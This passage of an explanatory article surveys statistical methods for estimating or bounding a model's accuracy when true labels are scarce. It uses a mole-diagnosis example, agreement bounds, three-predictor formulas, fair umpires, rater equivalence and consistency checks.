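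More labels per item can narrow the range. Maia Polo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Fréchet bounds for validating programmatic weak supervision*, study classifiers trained on many unreliable labels from keyword rules, crowdworkers or other models. They estimate how likely each true label is given each combination of unreliable labels, then calculate the lowest and highest accuracy that fit both this estimate and the classifier's observed answers. The range of 75% to 95% is the simplest case, with one unreliable label per item.

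Suppose we use a second source of labels to pick out 100 of the moles, and the dermatologist is wrong on 70 of them. The model also disagrees with her on 70 of the 100. At least 40 moles must be in both groups of 70, and the model is right on those. On the other 900 moles, she makes 30 errors and the model disagrees with her on 80, so the model is right on at least 790. The lower limit on the model's accuracy rises from 75% to 83% because the model disagrees with the dermatologist more often where she is unreliable.

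In practice, the ranges can be much wider. On a news-sorting task with four classes, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated that a classifier's accuracy was between 45% and 90%, and its actual accuracy was 80%. On a ten-class task, the range was 14% to 67% and the actual accuracy was 39%. They also tried choosing between models by their lower limits. On one set of film reviews, they ended up with a model that was right half the time, while using 100 true labels led them to one that was right 75% of the time.

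The method makes no assumption about how the classifier's errors relate to those in the cheap labels. But it first estimates how the cheap labels relate to the truth, and that estimate usually requires an assumption about how errors in different cheap labels relate to each other. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the limits may be meaningless if the estimate is wrong.

### An exact figure from independent errors

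If the model's errors are unrelated to the dermatologist's, the evaluator can work out the model's accuracy, m, from her error rate and A:

0.85 = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × (1 − m)

This gives 93.75%. A third predictor makes it possible to do without the error rate, as Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show for two-class tasks. If r is the dermatologist's accuracy, doubling the agreement rate for unrelated errors and subtracting one gives a product:

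2A − 1 = (2m − 1) × (2r − 1)

Each factor is one predictor's accuracy minus its error rate. Suppose a laboratory test of unknown accuracy t agrees with the model on 76.25% of the moles and with the dermatologist on 74%. There are now three equations for three unknowns:

- Model and dermatologist: 0.70 = (2m − 1) × (2r − 1)
- Model and laboratory test: 0.525 = (2m − 1) × (2t − 1)
- Dermatologist and laboratory test: 0.48 = (2r − 1) × (2t − 1)

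Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2m − 1)² = 0.7656. The square root is 0.875, so m is again 93.75%. The same steps give 90% for the dermatologist and 80% for the test. The root could also be −0.875, which would make the model right on only 6.25% of moles. Platanios and colleagues exclude this by assuming that every predictor is better than chance.

On 1,000 moles, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, a small increase from the 0.8 with a biopsy for every mole. The larger drawback is that the method assumes errors are unrelated within each of the three pairs.

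Platanios and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that decide whether a phrase names something such as a river or a drug. One classifier used the adjectives near the phrase, another the verbs, and a third the surrounding words in general, so they had fairly separate evidence. The estimated error rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and some fell outside the possible range of 0% to 50%. The measured joint error rates differed on average from the rates that independence predicts by about eight times the predicted rate.

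They therefore developed a second method, which allows for overlapping errors. Many combinations of error rates fit the observed agreements, and the method picks the one in which the errors are as close to independent as possible. With a fourth classifier added, the average miss fell to 0.5 points. On a harder task, eight classifiers used brain scans to tell which of two story passages a person was reading. The average miss on that task was 4.4 points with all eight classifiers and 11 points with only four.

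Preferring the least overlap between errors is a guess, and a wrong guess is easier to detect from the data when there are more predictors. With only three predictors, the second method gives the same answer as the independence formula whenever that answer is possible, even if the errors do overlap.

A fourth predictor also allows a partial test of independence. Four predictors can be split into two pairs in three ways. Each split gives a product, 2A − 1 for one pair multiplied by 2A − 1 for the other. If all the errors are independent, the three products are equal. A clear difference between them shows that some of the predictors share errors.

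Passing this test doesn't prove that the formula measures accuracy. Suppose all four predictors respond to whether a mole looks cancerous, with only independent errors in judging its appearance. They would pass the test, but the formula would return how often each one matches the appearance. Unlabelled data can't show whether the predictors are all tracking the truth or something else. *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2007) raises a related objection to latent class analysis, a family of statistical models that infer a hidden true state from several tests. These models don't define the disease in clinical terms, so it can be unclear what their results refer to.

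### The same accuracies with overlapping errors

In this example, the model's accuracy is still 93.75% and the dermatologist's is still 90%, but their errors overlap more. The laboratory test remains independent of both. Each row of the table shows what an evaluator would calculate.

| Shared errors (s) | A, as a lower bound | Range from the known error rate | Independence formula, error rate known | Three-predictor formula |
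|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625% (independent) | 85.0% | 75.0% to 95.0% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 2% | 87.8% | 77.8% to 97.8% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| 3.625% | 91.0% | 81.0% to 99.0% | 101.3% | 97.4% |
| 5.25% | 94.3% (too high) | 84.3% to 95.8% | 105.3% | 99.2% |

The independence formula is the first to fail as shared errors increase. Each extra percentage point of shared errors raises A by two points, which raises the formula's accuracy estimate by 2.5 points. When shared errors reach 3.625%, the estimate exceeds 100%, so the evaluator can see that it is wrong. At 2%, the estimate is more than three points too high but still looks plausible. The three-predictor formula is less sensitive to shared errors, but it never returns an impossible value in this example, so the evaluator cannot tell from the estimate alone that it is wrong.

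The agreement bound holds until the model repeats half of the dermatologist's errors, which means repeating errors on 5% of the moles. When it repeats errors on 5.25% of the moles, the bound is half a percentage point above the model's true accuracy. Only the range calculated from the dermatologist's known error rate contains the true accuracy in every row of the table, and that range is at least 11 percentage points wide.

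Rutjes and colleagues, who drew on 189 articles about medical tests, also conclude that corrections for an imperfect reference are useful if the evaluator has reliable information about the reference's error rate and how its errors correlate with those of the new test.

A more general correction shows which error rates matter. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, consider people who mark a model's answers as right or wrong. If the people accept a share h of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then:

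True accuracy = (share accepted − f) / (h − f)

Suppose reviewers accept 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, and they accept 90% of a model's answers overall. The model's accuracy is then (0.90 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or 93.75%. Dividing by 0.80 also makes the standard error 1.25 times that of the overall acceptance rate.

The independence formula is a special case of this correction. The dermatologist accepts a label when she agrees with it, so if her errors are unrelated to the model's, h is 90% and f is 10%. In the third row of the table, her overall error rate is still 10%, but she agrees with 58% of the model's wrong labels (3.625 out of 6.25), so f is 58% instead of 10%.

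The same can happen to the reviewers. If a model's wrong answers are persuasive enough that reviewers accept 60% of them, the same 90% acceptance rate means an accuracy of only 85.7%. An evaluator should therefore measure h and f on answers from the model under test, which requires trusted labels for some of those answers. Choi and colleagues point out that marking more answers can't remove the uncertainty from estimating h and f. If nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, a single mark per answer doesn't determine the accuracy.

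Replacing the reviewers with a language model rarely saves much human work. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs. Estimating the judge's h and f would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly in only six of those pairs, and in none on a second benchmark, which used images. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well. Correcting for Sonnet's errors would take four times as many human labels as direct checking, not counting the extra work of finding enough wrong answers.

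### Inferring accuracy from how often experts disagree

An evaluator with a panel of experts can estimate their error rate from their disagreements, then weight each item by how clear the panel's answer is. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, does this in four steps, using an example with ten cases, four classes (A to D) and four raters.

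The first step is to estimate the raters' accuracy, p. Lehner assumes that the raters work independently, are all equally accurate on every case, and choose each wrong class equally often. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²/3. In the example, 20 of the 60 pairs of ratings match, so the estimate of p is 50%.

The second step estimates how common each class is. The raters chose class A in 11 of their 40 ratings, or 27.5%. Correcting for cases they wrongly rated A, and for true A cases they rated as something else, raises the estimate to 32.5%.

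The third step uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each class for each case. In the first case, three raters chose C and one chose D. If C is true, three raters were right, each with probability 1/2, and the fourth mistook C for D, with probability 1/6. Any other class would require at least three mistakes, so the probability of C is 86%.

The fourth step groups the cases by the probability of their leading class, g, and counts how often the system chose that class. A system with accuracy x should choose it with probability x × g + (1 − x) × (1 − g)/3, so solving for x gives an estimate of accuracy for each group.

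| Average probability of the leading class (g) | Cases | System chose the leading class | Accuracy from the formula | Accuracy counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 1 | 1 | 103% | 100% |
| 84.9% | 3 | 2 | 77% | 77% |
| 65.7% | 2 | 0 | −21% | 0% |
| 54.8% | 2 | 2 | 214% | 100% |
| 32.5% | 2 | 1 | 275% | 100% |

The average over the ten cases is 73%. (Lehner's table lists 33% agreement in the fourth group, but the ratings and his total are both consistent with 100%.) Averaging the probabilities of the classes the system chose would be simpler and gives 47%. Lehner argues that this is always too low, because the system's choice of a class is evidence for that class.

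Four of the five groups give impossible values, which are cut back to 0% or 100%. Without the cuts, the average would be 127%. The example shows how the method works, but ten cases are far too few for the 73% to mean much. The system chose the leading class in six of the ten cases, so the agreement rate is 60%.

Lehner simulated the method with five classes and three raters, setting the system's accuracy to values from 10% to 90%. With raters who were 60% accurate and 5,000 cases, the estimates clustered tightly around the true values. With 200 cases, they were consistently within ten points of the true values. With 50 cases and raters who were only 40% accurate, the estimates had little relation to the true values.

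He then broke the assumptions by making some raters better than others, some cases harder, and some mistakes more common. Most of these changes made the raters agree more often, so the method overestimated their accuracy and gave too much weight to the leading class. It therefore underestimated the accuracy of good systems and overestimated that of bad ones. Varying the difficulty of the cases by 20 points either way lowered the estimate for a 90% accurate system to about 86%. With 40% accurate raters and all the changes at once, the estimate for such a system fell to around 60%.

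Lehner concludes that the estimates are conservative for systems that perform well, but his simulated system never learned from the raters. Its errors were independent of theirs, except that the same cases were hard for both. The estimates are too high in the earlier example where one item in ten misleads both the panel and the model. If the two classes are equally common, Lehner's method with a panel of three estimates the raters' accuracy at 90% when it is 80%, and the model's at 99.6% when it is 90%. The simple agreement rate, 96.9%, is closer to the model's true accuracy.

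### A third test as umpire

Often an evaluator needs to know only whether the model is better than the reference. Doctors have the same question when a new test may be more accurate than the standard one. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, recommend looking at the patients on whom the two tests disagree and using a "fair umpire" to decide which test is right. The umpire can be another test, a known cause of the disease, the response to treatment or what later happens to the patient. It can make mistakes, as long as it can tell sick patients from healthy ones and doesn't favour either test.

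Shared errors don't affect this comparison, because they lower both accuracies equally. With two classes, exactly one of the two predictors is right in each disagreement. If the model is right in a share d of them, then:

Model's accuracy − reference's accuracy = (2d − 1) × (1 − A)

The model is therefore better exactly when d is above 50%. Suppose the umpire is right in a share u of the disagreements, and equally often whichever predictor is right. It sides with the model in a share v:

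v = d × u + (1 − d) × (1 − u)

Equivalently, v − ½ = ½ × (2d − 1) × (2u − 1). If u is above 50%, then v is above 50% exactly when d is, so the umpire's majority verdict identifies the better predictor even if the evaluator doesn't know the exact value of u.

In the mole case with independent errors, the model is right in 62.5% of the disagreements. An umpire that is right 80% of the time sides with it in 57.5%, or about 86 of 150. A coin would produce 86 or more about 4% of the time, so this is only modest evidence. A perfect umpire would side with the model in about 94, and a coin would produce 94 or more roughly once in 800 tries. An 80% accurate umpire needs about three times as many disagreements to provide evidence as strong as a perfect umpire's.

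The method still works in the last row of the earlier table, where the agreement bound fails. With 5.25% shared errors, the model is right in 83% of the disagreements, and the same umpire sides with it in 70% of them. If the evaluator also knows that the dermatologist is right on 90% of moles, they can conclude from the umpire's verdict that the model is right on more than 90%.

It is difficult to find a fair umpire. Suppose the umpire is a second dermatologist who tends to make the same mistakes as the first. She is right in 90% of the disagreements where the first dermatologist is right, but in only 60% of those where the model is right. She then sides with the model in 41% of all the disagreements, although the model is right more often. An umpire with a known bias is still useful when she decides against the side she favours. If this umpire had sided with the model in most of the disagreements,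 that would have been strong evidence for the model, because the model would have to be right in more than 80% of them.

An umpire can also be unfair without sharing the model's or the labellers' errors. If it recognises harmless moles better than cancers, and the disagreements where the model is right are mostly about cancers, it is less accurate on those disagreements.

*Why We Might Not Need to Stress* (2020), a commentary on heart tests, applies the idea to a sensitive blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Some patients have a positive blood test but a clear stress test or angiogram, and others have the reverse. The commentary uses the patients' prognosis to judge which test was right. Treatment could bias this comparison. If doctors treat patients because a stress test or angiogram was positive, those patients may do well even though the result was correct,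 which would make that test look less accurate than it is.

Unlike the third test in discrepant analysis, the umpire ranks the two predictors without estimating their accuracy. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that, when no acceptable reference exists, researchers should examine whether a test's results predict what happens to patients instead of estimating its accuracy.

There is still little agreed procedure for acting on such a verdict. For *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues (2026) screened 5,396 studies and found 13 on how to establish a new reference test. They conclude that formal guidance has yet to be written.

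### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert to answer, but a specialist may still be able to rule out an answer. A cardiologist, for example, might not know what illness a patient has but be sure that it has nothing to do with the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such exclusions to estimate a model's accuracy.

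Each possible answer has its own specialist. For each question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in their field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer, with every wrong answer equally likely to be the one excluded. If the specialists are reliable, a model that is right never gives the excluded answer. With k possible answers, a model that is wrong gives it once in k − 1 times. Therefore:

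True accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) × (share of excluded answers that the model gave)

With four possible answers, a model that gives the excluded answer 2.08% of the time is wrong on 6.25% of questions, so we can calculate its accuracy as 93.75% without knowing the answer to any question.

An evaluator needs more exclusions than ordinary labels, because each exclusion carries less information than a full answer. Yin and colleagues calculate that matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes n × (1 + (k − 2)/accuracy) exclusions. For this model, that is about three times as many with four possible answers (k = 4) and about nine and a half times as many with ten. An evaluator who also has some ordinary labels can combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one.

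The formula also multiplies the specialists' mistakes. If 1% of the exclusions rule out the true answer, regardless of whether the model is right, the estimate falls from 93.75% to 91% with four possible answers and to about 85% with ten.

These random mistakes lower the model's estimated accuracy, but mistakes the model shares with the cardiologist raise it. If both mistake a lung disease for a heart disease, she answers "yes" when the evaluator asks her. The evaluator then counts the question among the ordinary labels, where the model's wrong answer counts as right, instead of among the exclusions, where it would have counted against the model.

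## What a certificate says and what it leaves open

A certificate covers one model, one kind of item and one group of people. In the worked case with five dermatologists and 1,000 moles, an evaluator could publish this:

> Version 2.1 of the classifier is right more often than the average member of our panel of five dermatologists on moles photographed at clinics A and B in 2025. From a random sample of 1,000 of these moles, we conclude with 95% confidence that the classifier is right on at least 89.7% of them and the average panel member on at most 87.8%. "Right" means the label matches whether the mole is cancerous. The conclusion assumes that the classifier corrects the panel vote's errors at least as often as it repeats them. We have not tested this assumption.

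An evaluator who has tested the assumption should replace the last sentence with the number of biopsies and their results. The 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that the assumption is false.

The certificate includes the version number because retraining can change which errors the model shares with the panel, even if its score stays the same. It includes the clinics and the year because the sample represents only the population of moles it was drawn from. If the clinics sent in only their sharpest photographs, the claim covers only sharp photographs.

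The claim should also describe the labellers and the information they had. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method could help decide when to prefer a model's diagnosis to a medical professional's. It can do that only if the panel consists of such professionals, and a dermatologist who sees one photograph has less information than she would in her clinic. They also mention court sentencing, but no observable fact makes one prison term the true label, so "right" would first need a definition.

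### The average labeller, the panel vote and the best expert

In the worked case, the average dermatologist is right on 80% of moles and the panel vote on 94.2%. A model that is right on 93%, with errors independent of the panel's, has an agreement rate A of 88.0%. This is above the human bound U of 86.3%, so a large enough test set would certify the model even though it is slightly less accurate than the vote.

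When this certified model disagrees with the vote, it is right only 45% of the time, so a clinic that adopted the model's label in every dispute would make more mistakes than before. The certificate does not show which disputed moles the model labelled correctly.

To show that a model beats the vote, the evaluator needs true labels for the cases where they disagree, or a fair umpire. The 97% accurate model in the worked case disagrees with the vote on about 84 of 1,000 moles and is right on about 56 of those 84. Coin flips would get at least 56 of 84 right less than once in 500 tries.

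The best member of a panel may be much more accurate than the panel's average. If four dermatologists are right on 76% of moles and a fifth is right on 96%, their average is 80%, so a model that is right on 90% beats the average but not the fifth dermatologist. U doesn't rule this out, because the average can be 86.3% even if one member is perfect and the others average 82.9%.

An evaluator who wants to claim that a model beats the best expert should choose that expert from earlier results, because whoever scores highest on the test itself may have been partly lucky. The evaluator then needs true labels for the items on which the expert and the model disagree. If the expert is right on 96% of moles and the model on 97%, with independent errors, the evaluator needs about 360 disagreements, from some 5,300 moles, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance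 level.

### Failures that an overall figure hides

A model that is right on 98% of harmless moles and 40% of cancers has an overall accuracy of 95.1% if cancers make up 5% of the moles. Compare it with a dermatologist who is right on 90% of each, for 10,000 moles:

| | Model | Dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, of 500 | 300 | 50 |
| False alarms, of 9,500 | 190 | 950 |
| All errors | 490 | 1,000 |

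The model makes half as many errors but misses six times as many cancers. If the panel has five such dermatologists and errors are independent, A is 94.3% and U is 92.5%, so the procedure would certify this model too. To find the failure, an evaluator could collect moles that biopsies have shown to be cancerous and count how many the model recognises.

The evaluator can compute a separate certificate for any group that can be identified without the true label, such as older patients or people with dark skin. But a group that makes up 5% of a 1,000-item test set has only 50 items. If the model agrees with the panel on 46 of them, the exact 95% interval for the agreement rate starts at 80.8%, so small groups need larger samples.

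Overall accuracy also changes with the mix of items. At a specialist clinic where 30% of the moles are cancerous, the same model would be right on 80.6% of them all, while the dermatologist would still be right on 90%. If the specialist clinic relied on a certificate from a general clinic, it would choose the less accurate of the two.

Using the model can change the items it classifies. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "fixed environment fallacy" for assuming that it won't. For example, if a journal used a language model to review papers, authors would start writing for the model. The same problem can arise when classifying online abuse, because people can change what they post, but not when classifying moles.

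### When the only truth is people's judgement

Suppose 90% of readers find one comment abusive and 60% find another abusive. Resnick and colleagues say this could mean either that both comments break the rules and the second is harder to judge, or that the first is simply more abusive. Under the second interpretation, disagreement between readers isn't error and there is no single true label, so there is no accuracy to certify.

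Resnick and colleagues measure a classifier by how often it matches a randomly chosen person. The evaluator scores it against each rater separately and averages the scores. Scoring it against a majority vote would distort the result. If 60% of readers find each comment in a set abusive, a filter that labels them all abusive matches a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time but scores close to 100% against the majority vote of a very large panel.

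Scoring filters against a panel's majority vote instead of a random reader can even reverse their ranking. Suppose 95% of readers agree about each clear comment, 55% agree about each borderline one, and 40% of comments are clear. A filter that sides with the majority on every clear comment and the minority on every borderline one matches a random reader 65% of the time. A second filter that does the opposite matches a random reader only 35% of the time, but it matches the majority vote of a very large panel on 60% of comments, compared with 40% for the first.

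### Rater equivalence

To make such scores easier to interpret, Resnick and colleagues calculate a classifier's rater equivalence, the size of the smallest panel of raters that would do as well. The evaluator sets aside one rater's label for each item, forms a panel from the remaining labels, and scores both the panel and the classifier against the labels set aside. The evaluator repeats this over many splits for panels of one, two, three and more raters, then plots the panels' average score against their size. The rater equivalence is the panel size at which this curve reaches the classifier's score. A value of 1.96 means the classifier does as well as a panel with two raters on 96% of the items and one on the rest.

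Combining the panel's labels crudely would make the classifier look better than it is, so Resnick and colleagues turn them into a forecast of the next person's label. If the next person chose "abusive" for 90% of the other items with two "abusive" labels and one "acceptable" label, the forecast for an item with those labels is a 90% chance of "abusive". The forecast scores higher the more probability it gives to the label the next person chose.

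By this measure, an early classifier of Wikipedia personal attacks from Google's Jigsaw unit was equivalent to 4.24 raters before its probabilities were adjusted and 7.63 after. Reddit votes were equivalent to 2.39 raters at predicting which of two pictures a person would prefer, although most of the pictures had hundreds or thousands of votes.

Rater equivalence can be a badly misleading measure of accuracy when a true label exists. In the earlier example, every labeller gets the same tenth of the moles wrong, and each is right on 80% of moles overall. The table shows how often each of three predictors matches a single labeller whose labels the evaluator has set aside.

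| Predictor | True accuracy | Matches the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 80% | 82.2% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 80.0% |
| Model misled by the same moles | 90% | 90.0% |

With a simple majority vote and agreement as the score, the perfect model is worth less than one rater, while no finite panel matches the misled model. This ranking would be right for abusive comments, because a filter that disagrees with every reader is wrong by definition, but it is backwards for moles. Without an audit, a certificate would also overstate the misled model's accuracy. Biopsies could reveal that error, but they would not change the rater equivalence, which does not depend on the true diagnoses.

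Resnick and colleagues argue against the kind of inference behind a certificate, because a perfect classifier and a much worse one that repeats every label error can get the same score. They conclude that no strong assumption about how the errors overlap is safe. The condition c ≥ s is still an assumption, though it is much weaker than independence and rules out the worse classifier.

They also think the problem is rare, because surgery, an investigation or the passage of time usually reveals the objective facts. Like Xu and colleagues, they urge evaluators to obtain true labels for at least a sample, so the two approaches differ little in practice for tasks like diagnosis. For toxicity or the sentiment of a film review, rater equivalence is usually the better measure, unless the evaluator is willing to define the truth as what most people would say.

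### Contradictions as an upper limit

A certificate gives only a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the bound is 89.7%, the model may be right on 90% of moles or on all of them. Contradictions between a model's answers can give an upper bound. If a classifier changes its label for 6% of moles when the photograph is flipped, one of the two labels is wrong each time, so its accuracy over both versions is at most 97%.

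Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They generated 200,000 positions without pawns, in which rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect the outcome. Yet doing so changed the rating by more than 0.5 in about 180 of them (0.09%), so at least one of the two ratings was off by more than 0.25. Making the program search eight times as many positions reduced the failures in their tests only three- to sevenfold.

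The resulting limit on accuracy can be very loose. Fluri and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects and for ten altered versions of each. It denied bail to 78 suspects but granted it to an altered version of the same suspect with a worse criminal record. At least 78 of the 17,160 decisions must be wrong, so the model's accuracy on them could still be as high as 99.5%.

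Passing such checks proves even less, since a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance never contradicts itself about whether an event will happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of up to 0.92 for one check, but that correcting a model's contradictions did not reliably improve its forecasts. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that 1,213 of the 2,014 errors that two recent language models made as judges were highly consistent answers.

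Disagreement between people also reveals errors. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, starts from the fact that two experts who disagree can't both be fully correct, whereas complete agreement rules nothing out. Applied to pairs of labellers, this gives a simple limit. At most one of the two is right whenever they disagree, so if two panel members agree on a share a of items on average, then:

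Accuracy of the average labeller ≤ (1 + a) / 2

This needs no assumption about the labellers, and for small panels it is tighter than U. In the worked case, it lowers the limit for the average dermatologist from 86.3% to 84%. With only three dermatologists, U was higher than A, so no test set could certify the model. The new limit of 84% is below that panel's A of 87.2%.

It also strengthens the case for StructBERT, the model that Xu and colleagues tested on film reviews. The new limit on the average labeller's accuracy is 94.1%, or 95.7% after a generous allowance for sampling error, and StructBERT's lower bound of 96.2% is above both. StructBERT's certificate therefore no longer depends on how the benchmark's developers assigned workers to sentences, though it still depends on the shared-errors condition.

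### Can superhuman performance always be measured?

*We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* (Manheim) argues that superhuman capability often can't be measured. If grandmasters had started grading chess programs' moves in 1970, their grades would have matched the programs' strength for decades. By the late 1990s this would have failed, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. We can still measure chess programs' strength by having them play each other, but there is no equivalent contest for diagnosis. If a model finds cancers that no doctor can see on the scans, it will appear to do worse than the doctors unless someone checks which patients later fall ill.

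A certificate from the agreement bound can show that a model beats the average labeller, without any contest or later outcome, provided the shared-errors condition holds. It can't show that a model is "superhuman" in Manheim's sense of far better than the best people. Even a perfect model gets a bound no higher than the panel vote's accuracy, which is 94.2% in the worked case, and the best expert may be more accurate than that.

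This is possible only because people make different mistakes and so disagree with each other. In Manheim's example, they all make the same mistake. Suppose 2% of moles are cancers that no dermatologist can recognise, and the panel is right about all the others. A model that misses the same cancers has an A of 100% and a true accuracy of 98%, while a model that finds them has an A of 98% and a true accuracy of 100%, so the better model gets the lower score. Because the dermatologists never disagree, the upper limit on their accuracy is 100%. Manheim is right that only the patients' later health would show which model is better.

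He thinks treatment is harder still, because doctors would reject a model's better prescriptions as mistakes and never learn that they work. That is a serious obstacle, but a randomised trial could overcome it. Some patients would receive the treatment the model recommended and others the one their doctors chose, so researchers could compare how the two groups fared without anyone judging the recommendations. The difficulty would be persuading doctors and an ethics committee to allow treatments they believe are wrong.
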